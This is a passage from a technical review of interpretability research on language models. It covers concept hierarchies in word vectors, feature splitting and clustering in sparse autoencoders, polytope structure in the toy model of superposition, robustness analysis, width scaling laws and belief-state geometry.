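| bird | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| fish | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| flower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| tree | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, has the same value for all four words. The next, with an eigenvalue of 1.1, is positive for animals and negative for plants. The last two, with eigenvalues of 0.5, separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Word vectors built from these eigenvectors have one coordinate for each, so the difference between animals and plants lies along one axis and the difference between bird and fish along a perpendicular one. Park and colleagues derived the same right angle from what a concept vector ought to do.

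Nava and Wyart proved that broad distinctions come before finer ones in any tree where each node has two branches, if association is positive and falls with distance. They then sampled small trees of 15 words from WordNet. In the word vectors of both word2vec and Gemma-2B, the main directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did with the words shuffled. This result did not depend on whitening, so it is more robust than the right angles in the earlier paper.

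They also computed the cosines between parents and child–parent differences for vectors built only from the fitted association curve. As in Gemma, these were close to 0 for true parents and far from it for random ones. A model can therefore pass the test without a special mechanism for hierarchies, though Gemma may still have one. The theory describes average associations, and individual pairs of words can differ considerably from them.

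### Languages and longer names

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Within each family, the languages formed a simplex roughly perpendicular to the vector for the family. Four points nearly always form a simplex (a tetrahedron), so the shape alone is little evidence of how the models store languages. A mixed group such as English, Dutch, Italian and Portuguese would be a useful comparison.

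Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that near-perpendicular directions can result from whitening in high dimensions, and look at the exceptions instead. Languages with more in common were closer together, and the vectors for related languages overlapped most. Relatedness doesn't explain all of the overlap, however. Contrasts involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. Steering along the language vectors shifted the scores of individual words as expected, but gave only limited control over the text the models wrote.

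All these studies examine the vectors of single tokens at the very end of the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked at intermediate layers and at names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They used four models from the Llama and Qwen families and five subjects, including places, people and organisms. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the name of a child concept to a later activation for its parent, then inverted the map to get a vector for each parent. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

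In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the right parent for 75 percent of names, averaged over the five subjects. With shuffled parents, accuracy was below 2 percent in all four models. The researchers also tried to change the parent. For example, at the token for "Tokyo", they subtracted the vector for "part of Japan" and added the one for "part of France". The new parent became more likely than the old one in 56 percent of cases, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same length. In Qwen3 14B, the vectors identified the parents of organisms with 80 percent accuracy but changed the model's answer only 12 percent of the time.

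### What would reveal a stored hierarchy

In a hierarchy, one concept can include another. For example, every field in mathematics is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Closeness is symmetric, so it can't show which concept includes the other. Gangloff tested whether activations show this for 201 mathematical concepts. For each concept, he averaged the activations on up to 90 generated texts about it and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy, but not which one includes the other. Word counts from the same texts reflected closeness at least as well, and after he removed what they could explain, the vectors no longer reflected it.

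The right angles did not appear either. With the estimator of Park and colleagues, the cosine that should be 0 was about −0.67 for true parents, barely different from the −0.70 for random ones. One likely reason is that each concept had its own texts, so the texts about rings did not automatically include those about fields. Gangloff also used whole texts instead of single words, so the comparison isn't decisive. The models did represent the direction in another form. A probe could detect from their activations whether an object, such as the integers, is an instance of a given structure, and the same kind of probe could not do this from word counts.

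The edits to "Tokyo" come closer to testing whether a model uses a hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues changed only the country, then asked Llama 3.1 8B about the country, region and continent. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the answers for region and continent stayed the same about 85 percent of the time. When the new country was on another continent, the answer for country changed in 30 percent of cases, the answer for region in 56 percent and the answer for continent in 63 percent.

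The continent changed twice as often as the country, which is odd. If the model had inferred the continent from the new country, the country should have changed at least as often. Perhaps the vector for France already contains the vector for Europe, as a child concept's vector contains its parent's in the theory of Park and colleagues, and the edit moved Tokyo to Europe directly. This is only a hint, because the questions about each level used different example prompts. Researchers could check by removing the Europe-minus-Asia direction from the edit. If the continent still changed with the country, the model would be using a stored link between the two, but if it stayed Asia, the vectors would merely overlap.

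Even an overlap might come from topics that often appear together, so the experiment also needs groups of words nested by topic rather than by kind. For example, words about surgery belong among words about hospitals, but a scalpel is not a kind of hospital. If the parent and child estimates share no words, right angles in both sorts of group would show that the geometry reflects nested topics in general. A hierarchy of kinds should also have one-way effects on the model's answers. Adding the mammal vector to an unfamiliar name should make the model treat it as an animal, while adding the animal vector should leave open whether it is a mammal. Generic high-dimensional geometry could not explain these effects if they occurred for kinds but not for topics with equally strong word associations.

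## Do features in real models cluster, and could polytopes be hidden among them?

The studies of weekdays, months and animals began with concepts the researchers had chosen. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder to get a dictionary of thousands or millions of features that nobody picked in advance, and examine the whole arrangement. In these dictionaries, features with related meanings tend to point in similar directions, which the uniform toy model does not predict. But the autoencoder can create some of this clustering itself, and it could also hide digons and triangles if the model contains them.

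### One feature becomes many

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of neuron outputs from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders' dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features. In larger dictionaries, several specific features replaced one broad feature, an effect the paper calls feature splitting. For example, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

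Of the three base64 features, one is active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The splitting does not form a simple tree, because features of one dictionary can merge as well as split in the next.

On a UMAP plot of the features from three dictionaries, the base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script and many other contexts. Bricken and colleagues conclude that similar features have small angles between them, although UMAP preserves angles poorly. They conjecture that the model has a large set of true features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad feature.

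They attribute the clustering to related features having similar effects. Several features for full stops in different contexts might all predict a space and a capital letter, so they would naturally produce similar neuron outputs, and confusing them would do little harm. The 2022 toy model had correlated features, but those features did not share effects in this way. Bricken and colleagues concluded that its theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem".

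In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They used cosine similarity to find the neighbours of several features. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were close to the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The neighbours of an immunology feature included clusters for immune disorders, particular diseases and vaccines, with a separate cluster for legal immunity at the edge.

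A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. These are selected examples, so they show that neighbourhoods of related features exist but not how much of a dictionary they cover.

### Parallelograms, lobes and an uneven spectrum

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied the structure of features in Gemma-2-2B at three scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms. If the step from a country to its capital is always the same vector, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form a parallelogram. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid. The researchers calculated the differences between all pairs of dictionary features and grouped similar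 ones together, but found mostly noise.

They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with a known relation. The parallelograms were poor here too, partly because the main direction of variation in the earliest layer reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern". They became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis removed such directions. But this method chooses the directions that best separate the known relations, so it would make the groups look tidier in any case. The parallelograms are therefore modest evidence about activations and not evidence about dictionary features.

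The result at the middle scale is more convincing. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 dictionary features from layer 12 were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They used only this record to sort the features into groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other contained features for English text. With three, the English features split roughly into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers.

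The lobes also occupied different regions of activation space. Groups based on co-activity matched groups based on cosine similarity better than shuffled groups did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero.

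At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of the dictionary features along each principal component. It fell as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. At layer 12, the first component has about nine times the variance of the hundredth. The toy polytopes are much more even. For unit vectors, the crowding value λ ranges only from 4/3 for a tetrahedron to 8/3 for a square antiprism, a factor of two. However, the model's activations had a flatter spectrum than the dictionary features, so the autoencoder may have added to the unevenness.

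Li and colleagues do not explain why any of this structure forms. Autoencoders are probably not the only cause. The excess interference that Borobia and colleagues measured almost vanished in a model with random weights, and Prieto and colleagues found topic clusters without using a sparse autoencoder. Other work has weakened the case for individual dictionary features. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers with different random starts and found that a typical feature in one had a close match in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72 between their activations. But Paulo and Belrose later found that only about 30 percent of features recurred when they retrained an autoencoder on the same model.

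### Why the uniform toy model has no such clusters

In the uniform toy model, all features are interchangeable, so a feature's position cannot reflect its meaning. Small angles between features also cause large errors. If two feature vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.9, then whenever one feature is active alone, the other gets a false reading of 0.9 before any bias. The largest positive overlap in a pentagon is 0.31, and the network produces even that much only when it lacks the room to avoid it. A tight cluster of base64 features would be among the worst arrangements. The best arrangement can differ when features occur together, as the toy experiments with correlated features showed.

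Features can cluster and still be represented linearly. Garg and colleagues proved that a network can read different features correctly with weighted sums even if their directions are almost the same. The vectors that read them then have to be long. If two features have a cosine of 0.95, reading one without interference from the other takes a vector about 3.2 times as long as the feature vector, which magnifies noise by the same factor. If the vectors for writing and reading must all have lengths near one, different features have to be nearly perpendicular. A model with tight clusters must therefore use long reading vectors or have some interference between related features.

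### How an autoencoder can create clusters

The clusters might also exist only in the autoencoder's dictionary, not in the model. Suppose a model represents "blue", "square" and "circle" by three perpendicular vectors of length one. To reconstruct a blue square from these, an autoencoder needs two coefficients of 1, and the standard penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between "blue" and "square" needs one coefficient of 1.41. If blue squares and blue circles are common enough, the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning a feature for each combination. The "blue square" and "blue circle" features then have a cosine of 0.5, although the model's own vectors are perpendicular.

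On this account, the features in small dictionaries may be closer to the model's own, and splitting produces combinations of them. Bricken and colleagues instead conjecture that the split features are closer. We can't tell which is right from the clusters alone.

The same arithmetic applies to features that fill a plane. A point on the unit circle halfway between the two axes needs coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a dictionary feature pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that adding such directions can lower the loss even when the axes already allow perfect reconstruction. They also prove that splitting is unavoidable when an autoencoder can use fewer features at once than the concept has dimensions. With one active feature at a time,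 each halving of the permitted error doubles their lower bound on the number of directions for a plane and quadruples it for three dimensions.

In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 dictionary features that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to representing the months supplied only 28 percent of the total activation. They also trained an autoencoder whose units are small subspaces instead of single directions. It needed 8 units for the month names, and one of them contained the whole ring of months in calendar order.

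How far splitting can go depends on the shape of the concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of dictionary features, each active on a short arc. They also simulated a dictionary of 100 million features for data with one very common feature manifold and many ordinary features. If the loss on the manifold falls slowly enough as dictionary features are added, nearly all of them end up representing the manifold, and the autoencoder learns only 3 million of the features in the data.

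Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave like this, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, as activations do when a feature varies in strength, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two dictionary features per dimension. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most features had a nearest neighbour closer than expected by chance, but few were almost parallel to it. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary they checked, those neighbours were never active.

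Gurnee and colleagues also found little sign of runaway splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve for character counts in the same way. Some features did split. For example, three features cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters but respond differently to line width.

Cosine similarity can also miss features that belong together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a curved concept took many more dictionary features than the curve has dimensions, and the features covered overlapping stretches of it. They call this dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others marked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company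 behind the study, shows a feature for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other.

Bhalla and colleagues then took nine dictionary features, three each for colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the three groups. Cosine similarity failed, but two measures of which features tend to be active together or separately succeeded. Although the test is small, it shows a weakness in the method Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle, which clustered features by cosine similarity and so may have missed other curved concepts.

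The type of autoencoder also matters. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type can find only concepts arranged the way its encoder assumes. They tested this on clusters of points in a plane, scoring how well single dictionary features matched each cluster, with 1 being perfect. A standard ReLU autoencoder scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, and at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could. Their own design, which measures distances to learned reference points, scored 1 for both. They also studied a vision model and a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, but not a large language model. If the result holds for large language models, two types of autoencoder could find different shapes in the same model.

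### Opposite pairs in real dictionaries

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of feature dimensionalities in a real language model. The closest thing to a search for digons is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, in which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked why some dictionary features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, when autoencoders are supposed to find rarely active ones. They found that these dense features tend to come in opposite pairs.

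They gave each dictionary feature a score that is near 1 if another feature's encoder and decoder vectors both point the opposite way. Two near-copies would also score near 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most features active on over 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma, for two types of autoencoder and at several layers.

These pairs look like digons but probably have a different cause. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two dictionary features in each pair represent opposite directions along a single line. The autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs a separate feature for each direction. One pair, for example, tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this explanation by proving that, under its assumptions, the best autoencoder splits a dense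 variable into two opposite features but uses only one for a variable that is zero more than half the time. It also cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which the pairs disappeared when coefficients could be negative.

Michaud and colleagues ran experiments on circles that suggest the same thing. They suspect that the two dictionary features per dimension are the positive and negative ends of each axis. An autoencoder could therefore turn one two-dimensional feature into a pair of perpendicular digons, which would look exactly like the toy model's solution for four sparse features.

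In the toy model, digons join rare and unrelated features. In the dictionaries Sun and colleagues examined, the score rose strongly with how often a feature was active, so rare features were the least likely to have an opposite partner. This is the best available evidence against digons in language models, but it depends on whether an autoencoder would show a digon if the model contained one.

Experiments with known features give mixed answers on whether a dictionary learns a separate feature for each member of an opposite pair. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard autoencoder with enough capacity learned both members as separate directions, while one that allowed negative coefficients learned a single direction per pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched each true feature to the most nearly parallel dictionary feature, ignoring sign. Both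 members of an opposite pair matched the same dictionary feature, with absolute cosines of up to 0.9998, but that feature was always active for one member and never for the other. All the inactive matches in the main experiment came from such pairs. A search for polytopes that counts only one dictionary feature on that line would miss the digon.

### Why dimensionality is hard to measure

The clearest sign of polytopes in the toy model was that feature dimensionalities clustered at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3. The formula divides by the total squared overlap of all features with a feature's direction, so errors anywhere in the list can change the result. For a digon with vectors of length one, the effects are large:

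| What the list contains | Measured dimensionality |
|---|---|
| Both features | 1/2 |
| Only one of them | 1 |
| Both, but one of them split into two near-copies | About 1/3 |
| Both, but one vector half as long | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Both, among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions | 0.11 |

The third row shows the effect of feature splitting. In an intact digon, each feature's total is 2. If the autoencoder replaces one feature with two near-copies that have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and −0.987 with the partner, the partner's total becomes 1 + 0.975 + 0.975 = 2.95, for a dimensionality of 0.34. Each copy has a total of 1 + 0.90 + 0.975 = 2.88, for a dimensionality of 0.35. A corner of a regular hexagon has a dimensionality of 1/3, so a researcher could mistake a split digon for a different polytope.

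Many features are also missing from the dictionaries, which has the opposite effect. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, though the model could name them all. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Starting from hand-picked concepts instead makes the problem worse. If a model had a million features, all in digons, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one complete digon.

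The fourth row matters because language features differ in frequency and importance, so a network may give them vectors of different lengths. The two dimensionalities still add up to 1, but neither is a recognisable fraction. Autoencoders often fix every dictionary vector at length one, which hides this difference instead of correcting for it.

The last row may be the most serious problem. In the toy model, different polytopes are perpendicular and add nothing to each other's total squared overlap, but in a dictionary thousands of small overlaps add up. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/2,304 with any feature, so 16,000 of them add about 7 to the total. A digon's dimensionality then falls to 1/9, or 0.11, and that of a feature without a partner falls to 1/8, or 0.125, a difference that would be hard to see in real data.

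Dimensionalities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so these 16,000 features in 2,304 dimensions have an average dimensionality of at most about 0.14. At most 4,608 of them could be in digons, where each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, so even a cleaner method could not put most of them at 1/2. A plot of dimensionalities without peaks at the toy models' fractions would therefore be weak evidence about whether a minority of features form polytopes.

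### A fair test

A better search would look at the cosines directly, because the cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths or on the other features in the dictionary. For each rare dictionary feature, researchers would record the most negative cosine with any other feature. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, that minimum is typically about −0.08. In a polytope the minimum is much lower: −1 for a digon, −0.81 for a pentagon, −0.5 for a triangle and −0.33 for a tetrahedron, so even a distorted polytope should stand out. Researchers would then check whether all the pairwise cosines in each candidate group match the shape.

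The activations should come from between layers, because the neuron outputs that Bricken and colleagues used cannot be negative after a ReLU, which leaves little room for opposite features. Researchers should also merge near-duplicate features and keep only those that recur when they retrain the autoencoder from different random initializations.

The search for polytopes needs two null models. One is a set of random directions with the same uneven spectrum as the dictionary, since a few crowded directions make large overlaps more common. The other is a dictionary trained on artificial activations that contain clusters, circles and dense variables but no polytopes, which would show how many opposite pairs the autoencoder produces by itself.

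Researchers would also have to measure how many polytopes the search misses. They could add artificial features to the model's real activations, arranging them in opposite pairs and triangles and making them as rare as real features. They could then retrain the autoencoder and count how many of the added shapes it recovers.

Researchers should also test whether each remaining digon consists of two separate features or the two ends of a single scale, such as early and late in a sentence, which can't occur together. Suppose "month name" and "legal text" appear to form a digon. In contracts that mention months, the two features should partly cancel, and both readings should be lower than in texts with only one of the properties. The researchers would have to label the texts by reading them, because the autoencoder receives only what is left after the cancellation.

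The toy model would gain support if rare, unrelated features had partners at the predicted cosines much more often than in either null model, with several types of autoencoder, and if those features cancelled as predicted. If the search found no more shapes in the model than in the null models, polytopes would be rare or absent at that layer, provided the search had recovered most of the added shapes. If it had missed most of them, the negative result would be only weak evidence against polytopes. Sun and colleagues' scores already cover part of the first step for digons, but without added pairs we can't tell how many digons their dictionaries missed.

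## What carries over from toy models to large ones

No one has yet run such a search for polytopes, so expectations about language models still rest on an inference from toy networks. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Derivation: a network trained under the toy model's assumptions arranges its features as polytopes.
2. Fit: language models meet those assumptions closely enough.
3. Stability: the polytopes survive small departures from the assumptions.
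4. Conclusion: language models arrange their features as polytopes.

Replications leave little doubt that the toy model's assumptions lead to polytopes. The disagreement is about whether those assumptions fit language models and whether the result holds when they change. Researchers who attribute the polytopes to the assumptions argue that these assumptions don't fit language, whose features differ in frequency and occur together. Engels and colleagues object that the toy model gives each feature a single number, which can't represent a concept that needs a plane, whatever the feature frequencies. Prieto and colleagues keep the toy network but drop the assumption that features are independent, while Karkada and colleagues also replace the network's task. Anyone who suspects that language models contain hidden polytopes can accept the whole argument from the toy model and attribute the failure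 to find them to the dictionaries used to extract features.

The mechanism still holds if the toy model's only problem is that its assumptions don't match real networks. We can put better assumptions into the same network and derive a different shape, as Prieto and colleagues did with word lists. But if small changes to the assumptions alter the shape, it is a poor guide to any real network, because none meets the assumptions exactly.

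Some shapes are much more stable than others. A pentagon collapses once one of its five features is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, but a digon can tolerate its two features often occurring together. Suppose two features are each active with probability p, and a share s of the inputs that contain one also contain the other. Extending the earlier calculation for two features in one dimension gives an average loss of sp/3 for a digon, p/3 for ignoring one feature, and p/3 − sp/4 for merging the two. If the features have to share a dimension, the digon is therefore the best of the three as long as s is below 4/7, which is slightly more than half. Changing the task disrupts the shapes more, as Scherlis and colleagues showed with their network.

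### Robustness analysis

Ecologists face a similar problem. Their models of animal populations leave out most of nature, and they have no complete theory they can use to work out how much each omission matters. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates this with predators and prey. In the simplest model, both populations rise and fall forever, and the size of the swings depends only on the starting numbers. Neither is true if the model limits how many prey the habitat can support. But in both models, a pesticide that kills both species lowers the average ratio of predators to prey. In the simplest model, this ratio is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the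 death rate of the predators. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so if each changes by 10 percent, the ratio falls by 18 percent. The formula is different when the habitat is limited, but the ratio still falls, as it does when each predator can eat only so much.

Weisberg's next step is to find the structure the models share. The result is a conditional statement that, other things being equal, a system with this structure will have this property.

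Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish changes to a model's parameters, to its structure and to its whole mathematical framework. The toy model of superposition has by now gone through many changes of the first two kinds:

| Change to the toy model | Kind of change | Do features share dimensions? | Do they form polytopes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Parameter | Yes, if sparse enough | Yes, but the shape varies |
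| One feature rarer than the others | Parameter | Yes | Digons survive, pentagons soon break |
| Correlated features | Structure | Yes | Sometimes |
| Output is a weighted sum of squares | Structure | Yes, if sparse enough | No, one large block |
| Word lists from real text | Structure | Yes | Circles and clusters in narrow networks |

Superposition persists through all of these changes to the toy model. Other things being equal, a network that has to represent more sparse features than it has dimensions will give them overlapping directions. The polytopes seem to depend more on the toy model's particular assumptions. Overlap alone does not prove that a network has too few dimensions, because the word vectors of Karkada and colleagues overlap even with dimensions to spare.

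Critics of Levins doubted that agreement between false models is evidence of anything. Orzack and Sober pointed out that a shared result is certain to be true only if at least one of the models is true. Weisberg replies that our confidence comes from past experience showing that the mathematics can represent the kind of system being modeled. This reply is weaker for superposition than for ecology, because Mendel and others dispute the framework that treats an activation as a sum of sparse features.

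Agreement can also come from assumptions that all the models share. Houkes and colleagues, following the philosopher William Wimsatt, call this illusory robustness. In every row of the table, the researchers supplied the list of features, and most of the networks are tiny and trained to reduce squared error. Varying a toy model tests only the variations that someone thought of. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity, importance and correlation, but they did not give their features an order, so they had no reason to expect an ordered circle. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) argue in *Multi model ensembles in climate science* that a set of climate models is a collection of best guesses, which need not cover the full range of possibilities. The same limit applies to toy networks, and adding ten more of the same type would not remove it.

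Houkes and colleagues note that a toy-model result can still be useful when it fails to carry over, because the failure shows which assumptions the result depends on. The polytopes depend, among other things, on features being independent and similarly frequent, and on a readout that discards negative interference.

### How it could happen and how it does

Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually happens. The toy model explains how a layer could store five features in two dimensions. To claim that language models store features in the same way, we would also need evidence that their features interfere with each other and that training arranges those features' directions to reduce the resulting errors.

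*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* describes toy models as highly idealised models that leave out known influences and whose idealisations modellers can't remove step by step. Some of the idealisations in the toy model of superposition can be removed this way. Prieto and colleagues replaced its invented features with real word lists, and then its single weight matrix with a small transformer.

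Language models might also form polytopes from independent, equally rare features, as the toy model predicts, but ordinary text may not contain enough of these features for the polytopes to appear. Researchers could test this by training narrow language models on text with thousands of made-up words inserted at random, each of which predicts its own made-up ending later in the passage. The model would have to remember each word until its ending arrived. If these features formed digons, the original argument would have failed because its assumptions about features don't match ordinary text. If they overlapped only as much as random directions do, despite a clear shortage of dimensions, the more likely explanations would be that the polytopes are unstable or that predicting text differs from reconstructing a list, as the toy model does.

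### Average overlap and the width of the model

The toy model's prediction about average overlap has held up better than its prediction about shape. Liu and colleagues kept the 2022 network but made some features more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control how many features it represented. With strong decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss depended on how often the ignored ones occurred. With negative weight decay, which pushed each feature's vector toward length one, it represented nearly all of them, and its loss fell in proportion to 1/m as the number of dimensions m grew, for a wide range of frequency distributions. The loss fell faster only when frequency dropped steeply from common features to rare ones.

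This law follows mostly from the number of vectors and dimensions. Dividing Shi and colleagues' lower bound on total squared overlap by the number of pairs shows that the average squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). That is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, roughly as in the small GPT-2, the minimum is only 1.5 percent below the average for random directions. Every tight frame of unit vectors reaches the lower bound. Sixty features in thirty dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/59 whether they form thirty digons or any other tight frame, so polytopes can't be inferred from the average.

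The shape had already changed in Liu and colleagues' toy networks. Their most strongly represented features came fairly close to an arrangement in which all pairs overlap by the same amount, whereas each feature in a digon overlaps with only one other feature.

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. They used four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps roughly followed 1/m, where m is the model's width. Liu and colleagues also fitted each model's loss as a constant, which extra width cannot reduce, plus a term proportional to 1/m^α. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width divides the second term by 1.88, compared with the toy model's prediction of 2. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

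The match is good, but it does not establish the cause. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must come from how the layers process information. They suggest that this part falls at a similar rate to the part caused by limited width, which would make the two hard to distinguish. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is still an open question and propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

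### Belief states

A toy result about uncertainty has also carried over to language models. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between states that an observer cannot see and emit a token at each move. One of their examples repeats a pattern of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts partway through can only assign a probability to each position in the pattern, and these probabilities are the belief state. After "01", the next digit must be the random one, while after "10" it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the two belief states give different probabilities for the digits after that.

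When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. They also did so when the map was fitted on 20 percent of the data and used to plot the rest. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre. In another process, many belief states gave the same prediction for the next token. There, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

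In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked for belief geometry in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions approached that distribution. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve, perpendicular to the first. When they steered the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predictions were much too spread out by the halfway point. Steering along the curve mostly avoided this. They conclude that describing beliefs by single straight directions is often inadequate.

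This does not contradict the toy result. A belief split evenly between a distribution with mean 300 and one with mean 700 differs from a belief with a single peak at 500. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 100, their mixture has two peaks and a standard deviation of 224. Even if the activations were a perfectly linear function of the beliefs, the activations for distributions with different means would therefore lie on a curve. The midpoint of a straight line between two of them would represent a mixture, which is more spread out than the single distribution with the same mean.

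In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the toy prediction more directly. They gave six open models, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these processes, which were therefore unlikely to appear in the language models' training data. Linear maps from the best layer recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In the later layers, replacing the belief at the last ten tokens with a different one shifted the predictions toward those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not.

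Those R² values are less impressive than they look. Sequences in which each token was independent, or depended only on the one before, also gave surprisingly high values for most processes, though the full process usually gave higher ones. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well. Because a belief determines the next-token prediction, they could not determine whether the rest of the belief influences the models' later predictions.

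The claim is also weaker than the one about polytopes. A linear map can turn any triangle into an equilateral one, so fitting such a map cannot recover the angles between directions, which distinguish polytopes such as the digon and the pentagon. A shape that only has to match up to a linear map is much more likely to carry over to large models.

It is less clear whether the result extends to ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a hidden Markov model determines the whole artificial language, and instead plants a variable with eight values in more natural text. It also distinguishes the geometry of beliefs from the geometry of concepts, which is the arrangement of the values themselves, such as the weekday circle.

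Gupta and colleagues tested prompts about flights whose day was uncertain. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle and beliefs combined linearly, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would lie 38 percent closer to the centre than either day and point toward Tuesday. The measured activations moved inward by less than that and stayed near the direction of one day, so the toy picture of beliefs doesn't hold within that plane. *Stories in Space* (2026) gives that picture more support. As a model read stories, its beliefs about their emotions and genres followed fairly smooth paths through a low-dimensional space. Steering toward sadness often raised anger too, and the similarity between emotions predicted such side effects.

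### Shape, quantity and function

The clock that small networks use for modular addition carried over in yet another way, since language models have circles of numbers and days but no experiment has shown them rotating one. The toy results compare as follows:

| Toy result | Shape | Quantity | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
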